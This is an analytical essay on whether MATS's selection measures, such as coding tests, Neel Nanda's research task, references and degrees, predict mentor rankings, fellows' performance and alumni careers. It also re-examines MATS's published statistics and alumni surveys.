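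MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the people who exceeded expectations on the test, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who nearly met them and 12% of those who fell below. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite score's for the same people. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test picked out different people from those who looked strongest on paper.

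That makes the test promising for people with modest CVs, but it might work differently for a wider group, because test-takers already had higher composite scores than the others who reached mentors. The test was also vulnerable to misuse of AI. MATS flagged 24 people for this, and their average score equalled that of the top group. Mentors still ranked three of them, the same proportion as in the lowest group.

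A take-home test from Anthropic's mentors gave a similar result. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between composite scores and results on that test among 87 people. All of them had already done well in selection, so the narrow range of scores could be hiding a stronger relation. Applicants who used AI to write their applications seem slightly less likely to be ranked. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that the share of text a detector attributed to AI predicted who would not be ranked, with an AUC of about 0.57.

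To measure what applicants believe about AI risk, MATS had them put AI risks in order and gave each a theory-of-change score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ordering matched a reference. This is narrower than the usual theory of change, which explains how someone's work will achieve a goal. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 3.8% of people in the lowest fifth of scores and 15.1% of those in the highest. The score's AUC is 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among those who reached mentors.

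A high score could come from careful thought about AI or from knowing which risks people in the field worry about most. Somebody who attends an AI safety group every week is more likely to know the expected answer than an equally thoughtful engineer who has never met anyone in the field.

### Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, runs a MATS stream that relies much less on CVs. Applicants choose a problem about how AI models work internally, investigate it, and submit a write-up with a short summary. Kidd calls this a ten-hour task, but in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), Nanda asks for about 12 hours and allows up to 20, plus two for the summary.

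In applications, Nanda looks for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and clear writing. The best ones teach Nanda something new. Applicants may use AI tools throughout, since they would use them on the job.

About 32 people advance to a paid, five-week online phase. They spend the first three weeks learning and doing small projects part-time, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research project. Nanda chooses about eight people for the main program, based largely on the quality of that project. The notice for the next round, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), describes the same five-week phase, running from February to early March.

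Nanda says this effort is meant to find the best applicants, including people who don't look good on paper. Five of the eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience with interpretability. But Nanda also calls the process "still super noisy".

Replacing CVs with a research task doesn't seem to reduce the share of fellows at doctoral level, perhaps because doctoral students have had more practice at research. The post lists the backgrounds of 33 people in Nanda's four most recent cohorts at the time. At least 12 (36%) were doctoral students, recent PhDs or postdocs, seven (21%) were undergraduates, and five had been software engineers. Among all MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, 28% were at doctoral level. With only 33 people, the difference could easily be chance, and interpretability may attract more academics than other subjects.

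The task has its own barriers. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the five-week phase. Somebody must also assess the write-ups. Kidd says such tests are harder to run for some other streams, which use less specific measures.

### Applicants whom the paper score would have rejected

The most informative cases are people who reached mentors even though the normal process would have screened them out. If mentors wanted many of them, the composite score left out something mentors value.

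Mentors ranked five (36%) of the 14 people who advanced on their coding scores in summer 2026. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares the two groups and concludes that the coding route added clear value.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Some of the 14 lowest scorers may be in that group only because their scores were missing. Those who advanced on coding had an average composite score of 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone on the empirical track who reached mentors, so they were not obviously weak by that measure, and it's unclear why it would have stopped them.

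A better benchmark is the 19% of people on the empirical track who were ranked by mentors after reaching them. At that rate, mentors would rank five or more people in a group of 14 about one time in ten. The result is encouraging for good programmers with unremarkable CVs, but one or two different decisions would have changed it a lot.

A second case comes from the 23 people in Nanda's five-week phase who also appeared in MATS's main process. Nine reached the required composite score and 14 did not. Mentors ranked people from both groups at about the same rate, five of the nine who reached it (56%) and eight of the 14 who did not (57%).

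Most of the rankings in the group of 14 probably came from Nanda's own process, which MATS ran alongside its main one. Nanda had chosen these people for a five-week phase and had seen their research during it, so their 57% can't be compared fairly with the 19% for ordinary applicants. Nor does it show that other mentors would have wanted them. With only 14 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly four fifths.

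MATS says the composite score correctly identified the 14 as below its standard, but this is circular because the score defines the standard. A mentor who had watched them work still wanted many of them, which is some reason to doubt that a low score means low ability. Their mentors' later ratings would be better evidence.

### Are references a second kind of credential?

A good reference can be evidence of ability, since the supervisor has seen how the person works. Earlier programs give people practice and often a finished project that a mentor can read. If people with these advantages get in more often, selectors may simply be recognising ability.

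Some of the figures fit that view. Applicants who listed more kinds of involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programs, were hardly more likely to be ranked, so merely collecting programs doesn't seem to help much. This is weak evidence, though, because a short course counted the same as a demanding research program. A fault in the application form also made the data on which programs people had attended unreliable.

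The opposite view is that references, like a famous university's name, partly reflect an applicant's opportunities. To get a reference, an applicant first needs someone in the field to supervise them, which depends partly on location, contacts and earlier selection. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that there would always be "gated access communities", some physical and some based on reputation online. He advised people in the United States who want technical safety jobs to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they can pick up unpublished knowledge in shared offices, but acknowledged that not everyone can afford to.

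Kidd also described MATS's selection as a "chain of trust", in which experts help choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. This means that people who understand the research make the decisions, but they may favour applicants whose referees they already know, even unintentionally.

For people who can't move, Kidd suggested spending three months at a program such as MATS or LASR Labs and then going home, or joining a remote one such as SPAR. But the programs that could supply a first reference have become very selective, so applicants they all reject may struggle to get evidence that would help their next application.

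Nanda's process partly avoids this circle, since an applicant can begin with a piece of work and no contacts. In summer 2025, five people whom Nanda didn't choose for the main program found other MATS mentors through the five-week phase. The phase had given them both a chance to show their work and a connection to the field, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two even here.

References are probably both evidence and a credential. MATS recommends pointing out to mentors which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors who looked only at where the referee works, instead of reading the reference for evidence about the applicant, would reward the connection even when the reference was lukewarm.

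### Does MATS now choose technical skill over understanding of AI risk?

Some critics think that MATS selects too much for technical skill. One is Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In the comments on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Habryka disputed Kidd's claim that MATS's bar had risen with every program for four years, replying that the quality of the median participant had clearly fallen over the last few cohorts. Habryka claimed that half of the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. They might be better machine-learning researchers, Habryka added, but they would contribute less to the field than people in the early cohorts.

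Kidd thought the claim about half of fellows was wrong. He said that CodeSignal scores, mentor ratings and the jobs people got afterwards had consistently improved, though he had no charts ready. He also pointed to the falling acceptance rate, and attributed the change Habryka saw to the growing share of mentors who do experimental work.

Habryka answered that these measures reward what employers want. If more mentors want machine-learning skill, they will rate fellows who have it more highly. The organisations with the most money to hire such people are often the ones building powerful AI. A low acceptance rate isn't conclusive either, since well-paid AI jobs attract many applicants who care little about safety. Kidd said Habryka was basically right about what mentors value, but considered it a strength of the program.

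The May 2026 analysis contradicts part of Kidd's defence. Kidd described a consistent increase in mentor ratings, but the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Ratings may have risen before summer 2024, and mentors may have become harder to impress as fellows improved. Higher coding scores wouldn't answer Habryka's criticism, because nobody in the exchange disputed that fellows had become better at technical work.

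Habryka relied on personal impressions, and others in the thread had mixed impressions. A person who attended MATS in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had fallen slightly, although the earlier cohort had more very weak people. This person wrote that some fellows in 2025 seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had joined the early cohorts, leaving fewer for the later, larger ones. In that case, the mix could have changed even if selectors had kept the same standards.

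The two sides also disagree about what the field needs. One defender of technical selection argued in a related discussion that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they need people who can run difficult experiments. A critic replied that a short program has little control over what its fellows do next, so their motivation is especially important. A skilled engineer who doesn't care about the risk could do good safety research for three months and then take a job making AI more powerful.

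Selection for summer 2026 took some account of views about risk. Among people who reached mentors, the theory-of-change score predicted the mentors' choices about as well as the CodeSignal test did, with an AUC of 0.61 for each. But putting risks in the expected order is much easier than explaining why AI might be dangerous. To test Habryka's claim, MATS could ask every new cohort to write a short answer to the same question about why AI might be dangerous, without AI or internet access, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which year they came from.

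## Do credentials predict how well fellows do during the program?

Application data, including education, predict only a modest part of the ratings mentors give MATS fellows. MATS hasn't published a figure for education alone, so the effect of a degree is unknown. Each rating, out of 10, averages the mentor's scores for the fellow's research execution, skill in their research area, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission.

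### Predicting ratings from applications

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports a separate regression for each of three cohorts. A regression finds the weighted combination of measures that best matches an outcome, here the mentor rating. For cohort 7.0 (winter 2024–25), the regression used education level, CodeSignal score, and counts of the skills that a language model had labelled familiar, applied or expert. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 (summer 2025 and winter 2026), MATS added human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

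| Cohort | Fellows | Measures | Variance explained | Expected if every measure were useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The last column is there because some of the fit is accidental. A regression chooses the weights that best match the fellows in the data, so even meaningless measures seem to explain some of the variance. With n fellows, p meaningless measures explain p / (n − 1) of it on average. Nine random numbers for each fellow in cohort 8.0 would explain about 9/66, or 14%.

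In cohort 7.0, the application data predicted fellows' performance no better than random numbers would. Chance is unlikely to explain the fit in cohort 8.0, but it would produce a fit as good as cohort 9.0's about one time in ten. After the usual adjustment for the number of measures, the application data explained about 0% of the variance in performance in cohort 7.0, 23% in 8.0 and 12% in 9.0.

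MATS says application data explain less than 25% of the variance, but its own table contradicts this. The adjusted figures would fit the statement, though MATS doesn't mention an adjustment. Its summary page, *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, also lists only 37 and 58 fellows for the first two regressions. If those numbers are right, chance accounts for more of the fit.

MATS shows the regression's weight for education only in a chart, with no margin of error. It entered education as a single, crude scale from the lowest level to the highest. If the levels are equally spaced, the regression treats the step from a bachelor's to a master's as equal to the step from a master's to a doctorate. The scale also doesn't account for where people studied.

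MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports results for models that exclude education and the coding test. The reviewers' four scores alone explained 16% of the variance in cohort 8.0 and 18% in cohort 9.0. Counts of labelled skills explained only 5% and 6%, little more than chance would. All these measures together explained 20% and 21%.

Adding education and the coding test raised the figure by about five percentage points in cohort 9.0, but adding two measures with no predictive value would have raised it by about three. The gain in cohort 8.0 was 14 points, but the model with these measures added covered 67 fellows instead of 86, which may account for some of the gain. These figures don't show how much of either gain came from education, or whether fellows with higher degrees got better or worse ratings.

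MATS identifies publication record as the most consistent signal among the reviewers' scores. This somewhat supports treating publications as evidence of ability, but MATS had this score for only two cohorts and gives no separate figure for how it relates to mentor ratings.

The results for references are mixed. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. The 32 with a referee at an AI safety organisation received an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. The 40 with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. MATS discusses only the first gap in its conclusions, although the second is larger.

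Neither gap is strong evidence. A gap as large as the second would appear by chance about one time in twenty, and MATS compared seven kinds of referee, which made a chance finding more likely. Knowing that a fellow had an AI safety referee also did not improve predictions that already used the reviewers' scores.

### The coding test

In all three cohorts, applicants with higher CodeSignal scores were more likely to be admitted, but admitted fellows with higher scores didn't get better mentor ratings. MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox". The table shows how well the scores predicted admission (AUC) and how they correlated with the overall mentor rating and each of its four parts.

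| Cohort | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Overall rating | Skill in research area | Research execution | AI safety knowledge | Commitment to mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.14 |

The AUCs are based on 499, 894 and 924 applicants, and the correlations with the overall rating are based on 57, 70 and 71 fellows. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so a strong positive correlation among fellows is very unlikely. The AUCs may be slightly too high, because MATS recorded a score of zero for applicants it caught cheating and presumably rejected most of them.

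MATS sees no consistent pattern in the four parts of the rating. But the correlation with commitment to the mission is negative in every cohort, and the pooled figure of about −0.25 is larger than chance would normally produce. This could mean that strong programmers tend to care less about AI safety, as critics of technical selection might expect, or it could be a by-product of how MATS chose its fellows.

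The CodeSignal coding test did slightly better at predicting performance on another programming task. During selection for the summer 2026 cohort, 87 MATS applicants completed a five-hour take-home test for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. According to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, their CodeSignal scores had a correlation of 0.15 with their take-home results. The 95% interval, from −0.08 to 0.36, includes zero, so the relation is uncertain.

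### Range restriction

Mentors can rate only the people MATS admits, so these correlations leave out more than nine tenths of applicants. Selecting people on a trait also weakens that trait's correlation with ratings among those admitted, an effect called range restriction. If everyone admitted had a nearly perfect coding score, the small differences between them couldn't predict much, even if coding mattered a great deal among applicants.

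R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard correction, which can be written as:

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among people admitted, R is the estimated correlation in the whole pool, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the pool divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. Suppose r is 0.10 and scores in the pool are twice as spread out, so u is 2. Then R = 0.20 / √1.03, or about 0.20, and the variance explained rises from 1% to about 4%.

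This correction never changes a correlation's sign, so it would make the coding test's negative correlations for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 more negative. Gross and Fleischman also explain, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, that the formula requires a straight-line relation between the measure and the outcome, even scatter around that line, and selection on that measure alone, whereas MATS selects on many things at once.

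### When one strength makes up for another

Selecting on several strengths causes a different problem. Suppose 400 people apply to a fellowship. Half have a PhD and half do well on a work test, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations contains 100 people. The fellowship admits everyone with at least one of these strengths. Mentors would give an applicant with neither a rating of 5. A good test result adds 2 points and a PhD adds 1.

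| Applicants | Number | Mentor rating | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD and good test result | 100 | 8 | Yes |
| PhD only | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| Good test result only | 100 | 7 | Yes |
| Neither | 100 | 5 | No |

Everyone admitted without a PhD did well on the test, compared with half of those admitted with one. So among the people admitted, having a PhD is associated with worse test results, even though the two were unrelated among applicants.

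The ratings also become misleading. Across the whole pool, people with PhDs would average 7 and everyone else 6. Among the people admitted, both groups average 7, so a PhD appears to make no difference even though it helps. If a PhD added nothing, the fellows with PhDs would average 6 and the others 7, and having a PhD would appear to lower a fellow's rating.

Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A ‘compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, use basketball to illustrate the problem. Among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, height did not correlate significantly with points scored or overall contribution. A narrow range of heights doesn't explain this, since the players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Very tall players can reach the NBA largely because of their height, but short players get in only if they are exceptional in other ways.

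The distortion can be large. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* gives an example in which a school admits the 200 of 1,000 applicants with the highest sum of test score and school grades. Among those admitted, test scores and grades have a correlation of −0.71. Huber and colleagues found in simulations that rejecting just 5% of applicants could make a useless test appear negatively related to success.

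### What survives

Huber and colleagues argue that a near-zero correlation between test scores and performance among people admitted can be evidence that the test works, because a useless test would show a negative correlation. MATS's pooled correlation is slightly negative, so we can't tell from this argument whether the coding test works.

A rough calculation shows what the figure could mean. Suppose MATS admits the top tenth of applicants on a weighted sum of their coding score and everything else it knows about them, and that these two parts are unrelated in the pool. The weights give the coding test an AUC of 0.75 for admission, close to the real figures. Everything else has a correlation of 0.3 with the mentor ratings that applicants would receive. If all the scores follow bell curves, the results are:

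| Coding test's correlation with mentor ratings among all applicants | Correlation among fellows |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | +0.07 |
| 0.3 | +0.17 |

The observed correlation of −0.09 is closest to the result for a test that doesn't predict ratings. But its interval reaches 0.05, so the true correlation among applicants could be nearly 0.2. A true correlation of 0.3 fits the data poorly unless the rest of the application predicts ratings much better than this example assumes.

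MATS therefore hasn't shown that programming ability is irrelevant to research, and equal ratings for fellows with and without doctorates wouldn't show that doctoral training is useless. The regressions reduce this problem by comparing fellows who are similar on the other measures, but they can't remove it because they leave out the interviews and work tests that mentors also relied on. A fellow with few credentials probably did well in those.

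The results still hold for the people MATS admitted. A mentor has no good reason to expect better work from a fellow with a perfect coding score than from one with a mediocre score.

They also somewhat support relying less on the coding test. The calculation justifies the test's weight only if its correlation with ratings is about 0.16 among applicants, which would correspond to about +0.03 among fellows. The observed correlation among fellows is lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. MATS recommended dropping or de-emphasising the test for autumn 2026, and the evidence supports de-emphasising it more than dropping it. MATS still uses a coding assessment in its winter 2027 round.

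### How good a measure are mentor ratings?

Mentor ratings are an imperfect measure of how well fellows do. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, depending on the cohort, compared with about 25% if the scores were unrelated. All four scores contribute almost equally to this general impression.

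MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow in one respect scores them highly in every respect. But some fellows may be good at all four things. Scores from one mentor can't distinguish between these explanations, but separate scores from a second mentor who knew the fellow's work could. Without those, the average is best treated as one person's overall opinion, not as four independent measurements.

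Different mentors also rate different fellows, and one mentor may give a 7 where another would give an 8. Suppose half the variation in ratings came from differences in how generous mentors were. If research experience had a correlation of 0.30 with fellows' actual performance, its correlation with their ratings would be only about 0.21. Poor measurement could therefore make a moderate effect of background hard to detect, especially in groups of about 60.

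Differences between mentors could also create a misleading link between credentials and ratings. If interpretability mentors took more fellows with doctorates and rated more strictly than other mentors, fellows with doctorates would get lower ratings on average even if their work was equally good. Comparing fellows within each stream would avoid this, but MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so many streams have too few people to compare.

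Changes in ratings over time are ambiguous for the same reason. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in 9.0, when MATS partly centralised its review. MATS writes that there was no clear jump in quality and puts the usual share at 25–35%, although its table ranges from 22% to 40%. MATS may have chosen better fellows for cohort 9.0, or its mentors may have rated more generously.

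MATS also measures fellows' work by having reviewers grade the research plans they write during the program. According to MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these grades correlated weakly with mentor ratings, at 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The grades had almost no relation to later publications.

Mentors may be right despite the low agreement, because planning research and carrying it out are different skills. MATS also suggests that the newest grading scheme may reward a plan's potential to reduce AI risk more than good execution. The low agreement means that "doing well" depends on who is judging, so a credential could predict one measure of success but not the other.

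### Evidence from research degrees

Evidence from a much larger group than MATS's small cohorts also casts doubt on how well admissions data predict research performance. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 4,659 alumni of 80 American programs that train doctors to become researchers. The study combined survey answers from 2015 with each person's undergraduate grades, medical school entrance test score, and the gap between college and the program. The data also included age, sex, citizenship and membership of an under-represented group.

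Brass and colleagues trained a statistical model on 70% of the alumni and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 20 times with different splits. This is a stricter test than MATS's, because fitting chance patterns in the training data doesn't improve a model's score. The model couldn't usefully predict who would finish within eight years, work somewhere suited to a research career, or spend at least half their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths of grades or test scores didn't help.

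The study also used fuller records for 593 people from two medical schools, including the 70 who left without both degrees. Adding the admissions committee's overall score didn't make it possible to predict who would leave, and the application data didn't predict how many papers people published during their PhDs. The committee's score took account of essays, references and interviews, so this is discouraging for holistic review as well as for grades.

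The study doesn't test the credentials most often discussed in AI safety. Everyone in it had a bachelor's degree, and the researchers didn't compare applicants' universities. Everyone had been admitted, so a person with poor grades had probably impressed the committee in some other way. Brass and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to applicants in general and that the range of committee scores may have been too narrow.

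They also set a fairly high standard for success, treating an AUC of 0.70 as the lowest acceptable. MATS's composite score would narrowly miss that standard among applicants who reached mentors. Their data did show weak relations. For example, average test scores differed significantly between alumni in research-friendly workplaces and the rest, but the two groups overlapped too much for the scores to help in judging individuals.

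References predicted performance better in a smaller study that measured research more directly. Hall (2017) examined biomedical PhD students who started at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Referees' ratings were related to how productive students were, as measured by first-author papers and time to finish, but test scores, grades, previous research experience and interview ratings were not. These students had all been admitted too, so the null results have the same weakness as those for MATS's coding test.

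Admissions data can still predict results among people who have passed a very selective process. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* that entrance test scores predicted students' academic results at elite American colleges much better than school grades did. This may not carry over to fellowships, because a research project is less like an entrance test than a college exam is, and a mentor rating usually reflects one person's judgment rather than the many combined in a grade average.

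The best evidence that prestigious credentials predict later success comes from economics. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading PhD program between 2013 and 2019. It tracked where applicants ended up, including those the program rejected, and which academic jobs people who applied in the first three years went on to hold. Including rejected applicants greatly reduces the selection problem that affects the MATS and MD-PhD data.

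Applicants with degrees from the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke or Chicago were twice as likely to get into a top-ten PhD program and much more likely to become assistant professors at a top-ten department. Applicants with better references and test scores also tended to get better jobs, but these effects were smaller than the university's. Among people who attended similarly ranked PhD programs, references still predicted who got the best jobs, but test scores did not.

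However, hiring committees at top departments may be impressed by the same university names as admissions committees. Bai and colleagues point out that elite universities select their undergraduates strictly, so the name may be a fair sign of ability. Their data can't show how much of the advantage comes from ability and how much from the name itself. A MATS mentor who has worked with a fellow for 12 weeks has less need to rely on the university's name, so the name could well affect mentor ratings less than it affects academic hiring.

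## Do alumni with different backgrounds end up in different places?

No AI safety fellowship seems to have published its alumni's jobs broken down by degree, university or earlier employer. Programs report overall results instead, and these suggest that most MATS alumni stay in AI safety. A few sources also give clues about how background could affect fellows' job searches.

### What alumni figures measure

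In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were in alignment work. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable.

The response rate implies there were about 157 alumni. The true share working in alignment could range from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. Both extremes are unlikely. Alumni still in the field probably replied more often, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among respondents.

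The survey's definition of success was also broad. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, but the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. Independent research can be a funded full-time job or something a person does between jobs.

The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. MATS did not compare the three groups' outcomes, and a comparison would have shown little because only about 14 respondents had PhDs. If 11 of them had been in alignment work, the true rate for people with PhDs could have been anywhere from 52% to 92%. The survey also took place after the program, so the PhD group includes anyone who finished a doctorate in between.

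MATS's later figures cover more people but come with less explanation. When recruiting for its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its summer 2026 announcement gave the same figure for alumni in general, and its autumn 2026 announcement again limited it to those who graduated before 2025. MATS's newest figure is 75%, for all alumni who graduated before 2026.

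The lower figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field. If two fifths of the alumni in the newer figure graduated in 2025 and the rate for everyone else stayed at 80%, a rate of about 68% among the 2025 graduates would bring the average down to 75%. None of these announcements explains how MATS classified doctoral students or people it couldn't trace.

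An outside count gives a similar result. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay classified the profiles quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of AI safety work, and calls the result directional. People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profile.

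### The closest things to a breakdown

ARENA reports both backgrounds and outcomes for its eighth round but does not connect them. Of the 26 people who finished, ARENA says six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months. Another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one was not planning to work in AI safety. ARENA does not report how many of the six with jobs were among the 12 people at doctoral level. All six had received their offers before the course began, so even a breakdown by degree would reflect whom ARENA admitted more than the effect of the course.

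The nearest thing to a comparison by background is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers. The camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor. The assessment traced 101 participants from three online camps and found that 21 later published work on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Only eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field.

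Up to 13 of the 21 new authors (62%) were therefore experienced researchers. Arb Research doesn't say how many of the participants who never published also had research experience, so we can't tell whether experience made a difference. It would have made a big one if, for example, only 20% of those participants had it, but none if 62% did.

Arb Research removed the experienced people because it wanted to count participants who would not have entered the field without the camp, and someone who already did research might well have published anyway. A program can therefore have its largest effect on people without strong backgrounds, even if its alumni with strong backgrounds have better results.

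Clay lists how academic background relates to later path as an open question for the LinkedIn data, but the data do allow a rough comparison between fellowships that recruit different people. Across all nine fellowships, 11.1% of alumni went on to another fellowship. The figure was 9.7% (three of 31) at PIBBSS, which aims at people with PhDs, and 6.9% at MATS. It was 20.2% at ERA, a research fellowship that Clay suspects takes people at an earlier stage. These differences fit the idea that less experienced people need more steps to reach a job, but the fellowships also differ in subject, prestige and length.

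### Can applications predict who will publish?

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict which fellows would later publish at least one paper. The measures were education level, CodeSignal score and counts of items rated familiar, applied or expert, plus the human reviewers' scores for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. MATS used much the same measures to predict mentor ratings.

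The AUC here measures how well each model separates fellows who later published from those who didn't. MATS tested each model on the same fellows it used to fit the model, which makes the AUC too high. The last column estimates the AUC this procedure would produce if none of the measures predicted publication, assuming the models used five measures for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 and nine for the others.

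| Cohort | Fellows in the model | Published | AUC (95% interval) | Expected from useless measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | about 0.70 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 (0.54–0.94) | about 0.76 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 (0.56–0.97) | about 0.90 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 (0.59–0.88) | about 0.74 |

MATS concludes that application data carry a moderate signal but warns that the figures are likely to be optimistic. The problem is worse than MATS warns, because random numbers would do about as well. A fitting method that limits this effect would lower the figures in the last column. The result for cohort 8.0 hints that MATS used such a method, so some real signal may remain, but only a test on other fellows would show how much.

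The publication record was the strongest single measure in both cohorts that had it. With nine measures, the same one would come top in both cohorts by chance about one time in nine. The finding is still believable, because people who have already written papers know how to finish one and may have others under way. MATS shows the weight for education only in a chart, so its table doesn't show whether fellows with higher degrees publish more.

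The models for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 also leave out many of the most productive fellows. MATS assigned each person to their latest cohort and gave the extension phases their own numbers, so someone who stayed on after cohort 8.0 counts under 8.1. In cohorts 5.0 to 8.0, 59% of fellows who left after the main program had published, compared with 75% of those who continued. The model for cohort 8.0 covers 21 people and omits the 75 in 8.1. If a doctorate helps fellows get into the extension, and the extension helps them publish, the model would not measure that advantage.

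Recent cohorts look much worse in these data mainly because they have had less time to publish and be cited. Only 14% of fellows in cohort 9.0 had a publication after about six months, compared with 62% in cohort 6.0 after about two years. Work from cohort 9.0 averaged 2 citations, compared with 33 for cohort 6.0. This difference in time can also distort comparisons by background. If newer cohorts contained more people with PhDs, combining all cohorts would make a PhD seem to reduce a fellow's chance of publishing. Comparing people within the same cohort avoids this problem.

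### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It gives outcomes for 106 of them by cohort but not by background. Overall, about 64% had published something since the program. As in the publication data, the rate was lowest for the newest alumni, at 40% in cohort 8.0 and 33% in 8.1.

The table's column for respondents working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, is probably wrong. It puts the share between 50% and 100% in every cohort, or 86 of the 106 respondents overall. But at about the same time, MATS described its alumni in AI safety as spread across AI companies, government bodies and nonprofits.

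The least plausible figures are for the two cohorts with 100% at frontier labs, 8.1 and 5.1. The 18 respondents from 8.1 had mostly joined MATS that summer and had only just finished the main program, if they had finished it. Cohort 5.1 had four respondents, and when MATS followed up that cohort in December 2024, it found only one of 18 people at a frontier lab. A coding mistake, such as counting every company or every mentor's employer as a frontier lab, would explain the column better than a surge in hiring. The column can't support any conclusion about who reaches the labs.

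The survey is more useful on why alumni think MATS helped them.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS writes that connections and a stronger CV dominate and that people named skills less often, but skills come first in the table. The text is more accurate if the CV, connections and references are grouped as ways of becoming known, since together they have 75 mentions. But the table has more mentions than respondents, so people could choose several answers, and the 75 mentions can count the same person up to three times.

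Skills also came first in the 2024 survey: when MATS asked how the program had helped alumni in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise. Fellows who arrive without a famous university or employer on their CV probably gain most from this career capital, because the others already have something employers recognise. This is a guess, since neither survey reports the answers by background.

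### Looking for a job in 2024

The best account of what one group of fellows did next covers the MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of the 36 people accepted answered questions about what they were doing. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, one worked at a technical safety organisation, one was building up skills in another industry and three had no job.

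That leaves three people without a stated destination. Elsewhere, MATS reports about 17% of the group, or three people, at established organisations, compared with 6% at technical safety organisations. The 17% may include people at employers outside AI safety.

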